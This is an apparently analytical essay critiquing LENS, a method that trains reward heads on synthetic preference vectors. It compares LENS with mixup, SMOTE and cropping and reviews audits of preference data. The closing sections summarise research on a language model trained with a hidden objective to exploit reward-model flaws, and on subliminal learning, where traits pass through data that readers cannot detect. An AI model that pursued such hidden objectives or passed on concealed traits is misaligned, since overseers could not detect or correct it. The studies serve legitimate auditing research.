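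The correct direction makes sense because the error from having few real pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, while the error from the VAE shrinks more slowly. The more real pairs a developer has, the more the VAE's error dominates. If *p* were above one half, the VAE's error would shrink faster than the other, and the theorem's condition would be correct.

Tao and colleagues measured *p* at about 0.26, which means that halving the reconstruction error takes about 14 times as many pairs. They also estimated *C* at 0.24 and *B* at 5.63, which puts the threshold at about 66 pairs. The theorem offers an improvement only to developers with fewer pairs than that, so Tao and colleagues are mistaken to present it as good news that almost any dataset has more. At the 1,000 pairs used in the main experiments, the ratio of the bounds approaches 1.9, and at 50,000 it approaches 4.9. No choice of *k*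 brings it below 1 in either case.

The argument wouldn't work even for a very small dataset, because the square root in the augmented bound counts all *kN* pairs as if people had judged each one independently. Suppose the VAE were perfect and the noise zero, so that every synthetic pair was an exact copy of its parent. With eight copies of the data, the VAE error would be zero and the bound would be 2.8 times smaller, but the best-fitting head would be the same as with one copy. If the bound counted only the real judgements, augmentation would never improve it.

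The second term is also flawed, because the proof lets the whole difference between a synthetic vector and its parent shrink with *N*. That difference comes partly from reconstruction error and partly from the noise, and collecting more parent pairs reduces only the reconstruction error.

Comparing upper bounds also can't show which error is smaller. If one error is at most 10 and another is at most 5, the first may still be 1 and the second 3. So the theorem doesn't explain why LENS improved the scores, and correcting the inequality wouldn't change that. The theorem doesn't rule out that LENS works either, since a method's error can be far below its bound.

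The estimated constants may be more informative than the theorem. Tao and colleagues fitted the formulas to losses measured on 10,000 held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, using a head trained on 100,000 pairs as a proxy for the best possible head, so the fitted curves should roughly match those measurements. With 1,000 parent pairs, the curves give an estimation error of 0.49 without augmentation and 0.81 with one synthetic pair for each real one. The augmented curve is also higher at every dataset size they used, from 100 to 50,000. If that is right, LENS increased the head's loss on human-labelled pairs while improving the Skywork scores of the responses the head picked.

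The augmented head might rank responses better and still be too confident, because multiplying all of a head's scores by five would leave its best-of-16 choices unchanged but greatly increase its loss on the pairs it gets wrong. The curves might also fit badly, since each has a fixed shape, and Tao and colleagues don't report the losses needed to check. Anyone with the trained heads could find out in minutes which one ranks better by counting how often each agrees with the human labels.

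### What the ablations say about the cause

Tao and colleagues cite the advantage of combining real and synthetic pairs as confirmation of Theorem 2. Nearly every explanation of LENS predicts this advantage, so it doesn't favour the theorem over the alternatives. It does suggest that the VAE loses something useful, which the real pairs put back. If a LENS vector preserved everything in its parent that matters for preference, the head should have done about as well without the parents.

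Fourfold augmentation added 0.25 points with 100 parent pairs and 0.53 with 1,000, and it still helped with 50,000. From the corrected theorem, we would instead expect the benefit to be greatest for tiny datasets.

Smoothing alone doesn't obviously predict a gain that grows with more data either, because a penalty usually helps most when data are scarcest. A penalty could still help at 50,000 pairs, which is not many for a head with a million weights. The growth from 100 to 1,000 pairs makes more sense if the benefit depends on how well the VAE has learned what winners have in common. If the VAE trained on the parent pairs alone, it had only 200 embeddings to fit half a million weights in the smallest experiment. This explanation is a guess based on two gains, though, and a point on the Skywork scale may not represent the same improvement at 0.7 as at 1.4.

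The bound for real pairs gives a rough estimate of how much a good assumption could help. It grows with the square root of *d*. If preferences really depended on only 16 known directions, *d* would fall from 4,096 to 16 and the bound would be 16 times smaller. A developer would have to collect 256 times as many judgements to get the same reduction. The estimate is crude, but it shows that LENS could produce a large gain without containing any new evidence.

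### Regularisers that go by that name

Other researchers have explicitly set out to regularise preference training, which makes their assumptions easier to examine. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, logits-SAM, that perturbs the model's weights rather than the training pairs. At each step, it finds a small change to the output layer's weights that increases the loss, then computes the update from the changed weights. This favours weights for which nearby values also give a low loss. Limiting the change to one layer makes the extra computation negligible.

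DPO tends to make preferred responses less likely. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the updates that push down the rejected response, which have their largest effects in directions where the loss curves sharply. They tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, with a training set made up entirely of text. As their analysis predicted, sharpness-aware training raised the probability of the preferred summaries and slowed the drop in probability of the rejected ones.

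The method in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* uses auxiliary networks to keep a model's internal states close to a reference model's. It raised the length-corrected win rate of Gemma2-2B on AlpacaEval from 27.8% to 29.7%, and gave Llama3-8B a similar lift. Simpler penalties on the same internal states did slightly worse than no penalty, with 27.0% for a fixed measure of squared distance and 27.5% for a smaller auxiliary network. The gain therefore depended on how the method measured closeness. The method assumes that the reference model's internal structure is sound, and the paper states that the model inherits any defects in it.

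### The missing controls

LENS needs the same kind of comparison, and the ones with direct noise and Gaussian sampling are not close enough. Three further controls would show which part of the procedure produces the gain. LENS runs quickly, so none of them would take long.

The easiest test is to decode each parent's code without adding noise and train on the result. If the score stayed near 1.96, the noise would be irrelevant and the benefit would come from the VAE's reconstructions. The existing result at a variance of 0.001 suggests a score of around 1.6, in which case both the noise and the reconstructions would matter.

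Another is to apply the slope penalty directly, which Bishop proposed as a practical alternative to training with noise. A developer would train the head on the 1,000 real pairs, compute how steeply its scores change along the decoder's 16 directions, and add that to the loss, with a weight tuned on validation data. This needs no invented pairs. If it matched LENS, developers could get the whole gain and still be able to read every labelled pair in the training set. If it fell clearly short, that would mean the synthetic pairs do something besides smoothing, and it would matter again whether their labels are right.

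The third control replaces the VAE with principal component analysis, which projects the parent embeddings onto the 16 directions in which they vary most, without using the labels. A head trained on those 16 numbers would show how much of the gain comes from discarding detail. The weak result with fully shared layers suggests that little of it does, so it is worth adding a direction that uses the labels. This direction runs from the average rejected embedding to the average preferred one and takes a few lines of code to compute. If a head with those 17 inputs did as well as LENS, the VAE would have done little more than compute an average. The developer could also check the added direction by sorting real responses along it and reading the ones that rank highest.

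## What image and tabular learning found about invented training examples

Researchers who work with images and tables have trained models on invented examples for more than twenty years, and have run many of the controls that LENS still lacks. Invented table rows most resemble LENS pairs, because the standard method for tables also makes new lists of numbers near real ones and copies the real ones' labels. With images, anyone can look at an invented example and see what went wrong.

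### Useful examples don't have to look real

DeVries and Taylor (2017) tried something close to LENS eight years earlier, in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*. They trained an autoencoder, which is like a VAE but gives each input a single fixed code. They then made new codes by adding noise to an existing code, moving it halfway towards a neighbour from the same class (interpolation), or moving it the same distance directly away from that neighbour (extrapolation). If an example has the code (2, 5) and its neighbour has (4, 1), interpolation gives (3, 3) and extrapolation gives (1, 7). Each new code kept the class label of the original.

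DeVries and Taylor then trained small classifiers on the codes. They used the same number of weight updates with and without added data, so longer training can't explain the differences. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the classifiers got wrong.

| Training codes | Spoken Arabic digits | Australian sign language |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 1.36 | 1.53 |
| With added noise | 1.10 | 1.67 |
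| With interpolation between neighbours | 1.57 | 1.87 |
| With extrapolation | 0.74 | 1.21 |

Extrapolation worked better than interpolation for DeVries and Taylor, even though interpolation produced more realistic examples. When they decoded interpolated codes for handwritten characters, the results looked very much like their parents, while extrapolated characters varied more. They concluded that augmentation needs to add variety. The result is clear for digits, but the sign-language differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. But in artificial datasets, extrapolation helped only where the boundary between classes was complicated. Where the boundary was simple, it did harm and interpolation helped.

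One of DeVries and Taylor's experiments is directly relevant to LENS, which decodes its codes before training on them. An image classifier trained on cropped photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, had an error rate of 11.3%. Adding decoded, extrapolated images to the training set raised it to 13.9%. But when DeVries and Taylor also passed the original images through the autoencoder, adding the extrapolated ones lowered the error from 18.5% to 17.7%. This is probably because the autoencoder lost detail, so decoded images differed from real ones in ways unrelated to their class.

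LENS also mixes decoded vectors with real ones, but its scores rose. Perhaps embeddings lose less in compression than photographs do, or the LENS decoder adds useful information it learned from the labels. Training the head on the codes would avoid the mismatch, but the LENS encoder treats preferred and rejected responses differently, and a new response hasn't been labeled as either.

It is also unclear whether inventing codes works better than altering the original inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeVries and Taylor cut their error from 1.09% to 0.95% by extrapolating codes, while shifting, rotating and scaling the images raised it to 1.48%. The increase is odd because such changes usually help with digits. *Augmentation Inside the Network* (2020) reports that Wong and colleagues, using the same dataset, got better results from distorting the images than from altering features,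 and the best results from adding real samples.

*mixup* (2017) introduced a method that makes no attempt at realism. It blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

*x*_new = *λx* + (1 − *λ*)*x*′

*y*_new = *λy* + (1 − *λ*)*y*′

Here *x* and *x*′ are the images, *y* and *y*′ are their labels, and *λ* is a random weight between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.7, the first image is a cat and the second is a dog. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image has brightness 170 in the blend, and the blend's label is 70% cat and 30% dog. A classifier that gives exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.61 on the blend, while one that is 99% sure it's a cat has a loss of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the classifier to change its answer gradually between the two images.

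Training an image classifier on blends of two images, such as a cat overlaid on a dog, can work well even though the blends don't look like real photographs. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, found that this method, called mixup, cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.5% to 4.2%, and on the harder CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%. Their explanation is that most blends fall where there are no real images, so the blended label has no true label to contradict. These blends only limit how the classifier behaves between real examples. This is the best precedent for the view that a synthetic vector can be useful without representing any text.

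With its default settings, however, mixup did not reduce error on four of the eight datasets that Guo and colleagues tried. Two of the four were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 cut to a fifth of their training images, and error on both rose slightly. It is worrying that mixup stopped helping when data became scarcer, because scarce data is the usual reason for inventing examples.

*Manifold Mixup* (2018) moves the blending inside the network. At each training step, the method picks a layer at random, runs two batches of examples up to that layer, blends their internal vectors and labels, and sends the result through the remaining layers. Training updates the whole network, including the layers below the blend, so the network can rearrange its representations until the blended vectors fit their blended labels. In LENS, the language model stays frozen, and only the head can adapt to the invented vectors.

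### When a blend lands on something real

The main danger in mixup is manifold intrusion, where a blend looks like a real example that has a different label. In Guo and colleagues' illustration, half of a handwritten "1" laid over half of a "5" looks like an "8". Mixup labels the blend half "1" and half "5", but the training set contains almost identical images labeled "8". A classifier can't match both labels, so it fits the real data less well. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup stops a classifier from fitting the original examples, but proves that this doesn't happen under mild conditions. Whether intrusion occurs therefore depends on the data, and a developer has to check each dataset for it.

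Guo and colleagues added two networks to mixup training. The first chooses which blending weights to allow for each pair of images. The second learns to tell blends from real images, and the first is trained to choose weights whose blends the second can recognise as fake. This lowered the error from mixup's 21.1% to 21.0% on CIFAR-100, and from 4.2% to 3.5% on CIFAR-10. On the four datasets where ordinary mixup had failed, the new version beat the unaugmented classifier. Without the second network, the CIFAR-100 error was 24.8%, so most of the gain there depended on keeping blends away from real images.

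The check worked much worse on internal vectors. When Guo and colleagues blended vectors just before the classifier's last layer, the loss that measures failure to separate blends from real examples rose to about 0.49, from around 0.003 with pixels, and the CIFAR-10 error rose from 3.5% to 4.9%. They suggest that images are harder to tell apart in that space. This was a single test at one layer, but LENS also works with vectors from the end of a network. If synthetic vectors there are hard to tell from real ones, a wrong label does the most damage, even though a developer might take the similarity as a good sign of realism.

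*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes a simpler remedy: favouring blends of inputs that lie close together. This makes sense for images, since nearby ones usually show the same kind of thing. It is less safe for responses, because a small edit like the missing "not" can change the meaning.

### How SMOTE invents rows in a table

Many tables have a rare class that matters more than the common one, such as tumours in a table of scans. A classifier can score well by predicting the common class every time. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, dealt with this by inventing more of the rare class. For each rare row, SMOTE does the following:

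1. Find the five most similar rows of the same rare class.
2. Pick one of the five at random.
3. Subtract the original row from it, multiply the difference by a random number between 0 and 1, and add the result to the original row.
4. Give the new row the rare label.

For a row (6, 4) whose chosen neighbour is (4, 3), the difference is (−2, −1). Multiplying that difference by a random number, here 0.5, and adding the result to the original row gives the new row (5, 3.5).

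Chawla and colleagues tested SMOTE on a table of mammograms with 260 calcifications and 10,923 normal cases. Removing some of the normal cases gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.926, and adding SMOTE raised it to 0.933. This area is the chance that the classifier ranks a random calcification above a random normal case. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite SMOTE.

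Like LENS, SMOTE copies a label without anyone checking that it still fits. The copied label can be wrong if the line between two rare rows passes through a region of common ones. Intharah and colleagues describe Hassanat and colleagues' test for this error, which hides some of the common rows, runs SMOTE on the rest, and counts how many new rows have a hidden common row as their nearest real neighbour. The test needs only distances and labels, so nobody has to know what the columns mean.

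SMOTE also works poorly when a table has many columns. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, found that it then leaves most classifiers biased towards the common class, and that randomly discarding common rows works better. One reason is that SMOTE leaves the average of the rare class where it was but shrinks the spread. If two rows are independent draws with variance *v* in some column, a point at a random position between them has variance

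*v* × (average of (1 − *λ*)² + average of *λ*²) = *v* × (⅓ + ⅓) = ⅔*v*

so the invented rows vary a third less than real ones. In a table with few columns and many rows, nearest neighbours are close together and this matters little. With thousands of columns, even the nearest neighbour is far away, and the formula becomes a fair approximation.

LENS also has more columns than examples, with 4,096 entries per embedding and 1,000 pairs, but it compresses the embeddings before adding noise. Blagus and Lusa found that SMOTE did help one kind of classifier, which looks up the nearest examples, once they had reduced the number of columns. Similarly, Tao and colleagues found that noise helped when they added it to LENS's 16-number code but did little when they added it to the full embedding. This kind of method may need compression to work at all, even though compression discards detail.

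### What a better average can hide

Random cropping is one of the most common ways to augment photographs. It cuts out part of a picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, enlarges that part and keeps the label. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained 20 networks for each amount of cropping on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaged the results. Stronger cropping raised the average accuracy across all classes, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

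*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) had already compared random cropping with a fixed centre crop, and found that random cropping hurt about 12% of the classes. "Cassette player" lost 22 percentage points and got worse in every comparison. The names of the affected classes showed no pattern that could have been used to predict the list. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to mixup and similar methods.

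Weight decay, which penalises large weights and invents no examples, was no fairer than cropping, although Balestriero and colleagues had expected it to be. In their statistical test on the same kind of network, cropping failed to raise accuracy in 4.5% of classes and weight decay in 30%. This weakens the defence that synthetic pairs only smooth the reward function, because smoothing can itself make a model worse on some kinds of input while improving the average.

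The damage can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a simple classifier on top to recognise species of plants and animals. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% when the original training had used random cropping. A reward head on frozen embeddings is built in the same way, so it may inherit weaknesses that come from the language model's training rather than from the preference data.

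Later work found that some of the apparent damage came from how the test images were labelled. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) graded similar networks with improved labels, made by people who reviewed the test images and accepted every label that fitted. For the 50 classes that cropping had hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. With the improved labels, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest under the strongest cropping. Many of the apparent errors on that class had been reasonable answers that the original labels marked as wrong.

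Some of the damage was real, however. A tight crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel. The crop is still labeled "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the worst-affected classes and found that about half were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

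Turning off cropping for the classes it harmed lowered their accuracy further, from 54% to 43% on the 50 affected classes. The cropped photographs of cars were causing the errors on wheels, and they stayed in the training data while the photographs of wheels lost the benefit of augmentation. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the 50 classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". This raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56% and lowered average accuracy over all classes by only 0.1 points.

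Something similar could happen with preferences. In HH-RLHF, a full answer often wins the comparisons about helpfulness, while a refusal may win those about harm. If training on copies of winning refusals led the head to score refusals higher in general, the damage would show up on ordinary questions that only sound dangerous. The headline LENS results are averaged over the whole dataset, so the gain of 0.77 points at 8× could be the same on every prompt, or it could combine a gain of 1.0 on nine prompts in ten with a loss of 1.3 on the tenth. Scoring the two kinds of comparison separately would be an easy first check.

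### How SMOTE distorts probabilities

A doctor who uses a risk model usually wants to know how likely a disease is, as well as which patients rank highest. SMOTE distorts the model's probability estimates. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a developer uses SMOTE to add synthetic patients until half of the table has it. Even if the synthetic patients were perfectly realistic, this would multiply the predicted odds of disease by 19. A patient whose true risk is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would get predicted odds of 19 to 9, or a risk of 68%.

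Evidence from medicine agrees with this arithmetic. According to Intharah and colleagues' summary, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found that SMOTE and two simpler ways of balancing the data made logistic regression strongly overestimate risk. The models trained on balanced data ranked patients no better than a model trained on the original data. They caught more of the sick patients, but a developer could catch as many by lowering the risk at which the original model raises an alarm. Andersen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients, where balancing did not consistently improve ranking and made the predicted probabilities worse.

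For two decades, the usual measures made it hard to see that SMOTE can make a classifier's predicted probabilities less accurate. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling in 636 combinations of dataset and classifier. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of them on a measure that rewards balanced accuracy across the two classes, but in only 49.7% on the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking. It made the probabilities less accurate in 470 of the 636. None of the 71 earlier studies they audited reported whether the probabilities were accurate.

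This distortion shouldn't affect a reward model. Preference pairs have no rare class, because swapping the two responses turns a win for the first into a win for the second. The repeated labels in LENS could still make the head overconfident, and best-of-16 wouldn't detect it.

### What a table can be tested for

Columns in a table usually have meanings that imply rules. For example, a patient's lowest blood pressure can't exceed the highest, and a bill should equal price times quantity. A developer can write these rules down and have a program check every invented row against them, without anyone having to judge whether the row looks plausible.

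The rules SMOTE can break depend on how it blends two rows. The original paper's text describes using one random number for the whole row, which preserves any rule of the form "minimum is at most maximum" that both original rows obey. The paper's pseudo-code draws a new random number for each column, so blending a row with minimum 1 and maximum 2 and a row with minimum 5 and maximum 6 could give a minimum of 4.6 and a maximum of 2.4. Both methods can break rules that involve multiplication. For example, averaging a bill for 2 items at $10 each, totalling $20, and one for 4 items at $20 each, totalling $80, gives a bill for 3 items at $15 each with a total of $50 instead of $45.

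Chawla and colleagues ran into this problem with a dataset from a simulation of a can being crushed, in which each row describes a point on the can. SMOTE blended physical measurements without accounting for the can's shape, so it could create points beneath the surface. They therefore used less SMOTE than on the other datasets. The area under the ROC curve was 0.956 when they increased the rare class by half and 0.947 when they added five times its original number. The drop is small, but they could explain the problem because they knew what the numbers stood for.

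Hardly any rules of this kind exist for embeddings, because their entries have no agreed meaning. One does exist if LENS takes its vectors after Llama's final normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed overall size and then multiplies every entry by a known weight. A developer could divide out the weights and check the size, and a vector that failed could not have come from any text. But rescaling the vector would make it pass, and the check does not test what a response means or whether anyone would prefer it.

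Researchers can also blend examples as text. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LM-mixup*, trained a language model to merge several poor examples on the same topic into one better example, which anyone can read and check for mistakes. A chat model trained on 10,000 examples, including both merged texts and good originals, matched or beat one trained on the full pool of 300,000.

Researchers don't always inspect invented data, even when they can read it. Only 6 of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues audited examined the resampled data directly. The rest judged it by the classifier's scores, as Tao and colleagues mostly did with their own data.

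### Whether invented rows still improve prediction

Synthetic rows have looked less useful as classifiers have improved. In Kovács's 2019 comparison of 85 methods on 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average area under the ROC curve from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree, a fairly weak classifier. Intharah and colleagues describe several recent comparisons with stronger ones:

- Sakho and colleagues (2026) tried ten ways of rebalancing 13 datasets, some of which used modern generative models. On most datasets, leaving the data alone did about as well.
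- Liu and Luo (2026) compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets and found that none was best throughout. SMOTE and similar methods did better when there were more than two classes.
- Yadav and Vijay (2025) registered their plan before testing a new method of their own, and found it no better than giving rare rows more weight or doing nothing.

Intharah and colleagues also tested TabPFN-3.5, a model trained on millions of artificial tables before any real ones. Across 38 tasks, adding SMOTE rows lowered the area under the ROC curve by a median of 0.017 and made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Artificial data evidently helped to build this model, so the harm must come from something more specific to the SMOTE rows. A plausible explanation is that the model already had good assumptions about tables, and SMOTE replaced them with a cruder one.

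The LENS head starts with no assumptions about preferences and has little training data, so it is a weak learner, the kind that invented data has helped most. A developer who started with a head already trained on public preference data might see a much smaller gain.

The history of SMOTE also gives reason for caution when a method's inventors do the testing. In papers that proposed a new version, the new version beat the original in 79% of comparisons that had a winner, and researchers declared their own method the best in 68 of 69 papers. In about half of the audited studies, researchers chose settings using the same data they then used for the final scores. Most of these gains shrank when other people compared the methods with simple alternatives, such as moving a threshold. Most of the evidence for LENS comes from its inventors, and the simple alternatives, such as a direct penalty on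 steep scores, remain untested.

Leaks between training and test data caused some of the most impressive false results. Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) found more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth after running SMOTE before splitting the data. The near-perfect results disappeared when the order was reversed. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications make the same mistake. With LENS, a developer would have to hold back test pairs before training the VAE, since the VAE also learns from the labels.

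### Where preference pairs are different

An image has a class on its own, but a response is preferred only relative to another response, so intrusion would look different in preference data. To find a false "8", someone can compare one blended image with real eights. A synthetic summary can closely match a real summary and still belong to a mislabeled pair, because the noise has made the rejected summary better than the preferred one. A check has to consider both vectors together, and there will rarely be a judged pair of real responses close to both.

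Mixup has a sensible equivalent for pairs, which is to blend the pair "A, then B" with the same pair in reverse order. With a weight of 0.7, the first position holds 70% of A and 30% of B, the second holds the opposite, and the label gives the first position a 70% chance of winning. If the head is a weighted sum, the first position's lead in score is 0.4 times A's original lead over B. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the blended lead is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so training pulls A's original lead towards 2.1. This limits overconfidence, but for such a head a penalty on large leads could do the same without invented vectors.

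The more useful idea to borrow is to weaken the label as an example becomes less certain. LENS gives a synthetic pair the same full-strength label as its parent. If about 28% of synthetic labels are wrong, as the earlier estimate suggests, a developer could label each synthetic pair as 72% likely to be in the right order. The loss would then be lowest at a lead of 0.94, so one mistaken judgement could not keep pushing the wrong response further ahead.

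*MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) already makes a similar adjustment to preference pairs for models that answer questions about images. Each pair has one correct answer and two images, with the original as the winner and a blend of it with another image as the loser. Training makes the answer more likely given the original than given the blend, and requires a smaller lead when more of the original remains in the blend. There is good reason to expect the label to be right, because blending removes some of what the answer describes. With LENS, nobody knows whether noise in a code makes the response better or worse.

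The correct label is also harder to establish for a preference than for an image or a diagnosis. Nearly everyone agrees that a picture shows an "8", and a biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, but no later event reveals which of two summaries was better, and careful people often disagree about it. Even with ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues could separate real damage from bad labels only because people had relabelled the pictures. A developer can have people relabel the real pairs behind a LENS dataset, and can ask more people to judge the responses that the finished reward model picks. But nobody can relabel the synthetic pairs, because they have no text to read.

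## What people find when they read preference data, and what they miss

Nobody can read a synthetic pair. How much a developer loses as a result depends on what people find when they read ordinary preference data, and they sometimes find serious faults.

### Bad answers with perfect scores

UltraFeedback is a large public dataset of prompts with answers from several language models. GPT-4 rated each answer on particular qualities, gave it an overall score and wrote a critique. Developers turned the scores into preference pairs and used them to train open chat models such as Zephyr.

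In 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes tools for labelling data, sorted the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback dataset by score and read from the top. Some of the best-scoring answers were bad. GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative, but the recorded score was usually 10, the maximum. The mismatch looks like a mistake in the scoring process rather than an unusual preference in GPT-4. The staff found hundreds of such cases, reported a bug to UltraFeedback's developers, and narrowed the suspect answers down to about 2,000.

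Without waiting for a repair, Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of GPT-4's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the preferred answer changed for about half of the prompts. Most of those changes came from switching to a different measure of quality, not from correcting the bug, because the 2,000 suspect cases are only about 3% of the 63,600 rows in the new dataset.

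Argilla trained a model called Notus with the same recipe as Zephyr, changing only the preference data, and the benchmark scores barely changed. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval against Zephyr's 90.6%, and 7.30 against 7.34 on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality. A developer who looked only at final scores would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the original data, and Tao and colleagues had mostly final scores to rely on with LENS.

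Reading also exposed a scoring error in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), which tested whether a misleading hint makes language models answer wrongly. The prompt asked for a source marker after the answer, and the scoring program treated the marker as part of the answer. The program marked 154 of 400 answers correct without a hint and none of 400 with a wrong one, so the hint's effect looked enormous. With the markers deleted, all 800 answers were correct. This was an evaluation, but a program with the same fault could just as easily produce thousands of wrong preference labels.

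### What annotators turned out to prefer

Some faults appear only as a tendency across many pairs, such as a preference for confident answers. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find these tendencies without guessing them in advance.

1. They compute a text embedding for each response and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a vector from a few active features, learns 32 features from these differences. On average, about four are active for any one pair.
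2. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what separates the two responses. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep it only if the results track the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The method starts from vectors, as LENS does, but its descriptions come from text.

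HH-RLHF supplied half the parent pairs in the LENS experiments. In that dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's predicted win rate by 14 percentage points. The annotators may just have wanted a useful answer, but a reward model could learn from their choices that admitting doubt is bad. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar tool to the same dataset and reports that raters consistently preferred unhelpful responses to harmful ones, which left spurious correlations in the data.

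On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found models that correctly refused toxic requests losing to models that often produced unsafe content. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test did not change measurably. The correction took no new human labels, though the model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions.

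Descriptions of preference data can mislead readers who don't check the examples. In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points. The pairs suggested that this was because the responses brought up sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still carry the penalty over to questions where sustainability matters.

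The method's features achieve only about 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. If annotators rewarded false statements in a pleasant tone, the method would probably detect only the tone.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) uses other reward models to look for hidden criteria. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with UltraFeedback's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of 500 random pairs. A scorer trained on safety judgements agreed on only 45.2%, slightly worse than chance. UltraFeedback's labels therefore seem to favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety. Nobody has to read the pairs for this check, but it only works on text. A reward model built on a different language model can't score a LENS vector, because each language model has its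 own embedding space.

### Investigators with and without the data

In these cases the people who found a fault chose where to look. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, including flaws it had encountered only in invented documents. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this objective, to investigate the model.

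Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the data alone helped, because the fourth team lacked the weights too. The successful teams searched the training data and also used behavioural tests and sparse autoencoders. The data were also unusually informative, because the invented documents described the reward models' flaws in plain language, whereas preference data rarely come with a written account of their flaws.

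### Traits that no example shows

People usually read only a small sample. If 3% of pairs have an obvious fault, someone who reads 100 random pairs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 0.1% have it, the chance is about 10%. Argilla's staff improved their chances of finding faults by sorting the answers first. Readers also disagree about which response is better, so a label that looks wrong may only reflect a different preference. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend.

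Reading more carefully doesn't always help. In subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a language model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard incorrectly formatted output. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

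Hu and colleagues also gave a language model examples of the numbers and had it propose, over many rounds, the instruction behind them. They showed it how well each earlier proposal fitted the data. In 20 runs on data from four animals, it never named the right animal.

There is some dispute about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends heavily on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% with an empty system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%. The researchers also found no transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, and concluded that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

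*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has since corrected that conclusion. With 25,800 lists of numbers, a fully trained student named cats 3% of the time, while a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also picked up the preference strongly. Penalizing large weight changes strengthened the transfer too. These results count against the idea that smoothing makes unreadable data harmless, although the experiments used whole language models, not reward heads.

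Numbers are an extreme case because they give a reader nothing to understand. People sometimes do better with ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the teacher's favourite subject. Feng and colleagues report that later work found people and language models can often spot subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers.

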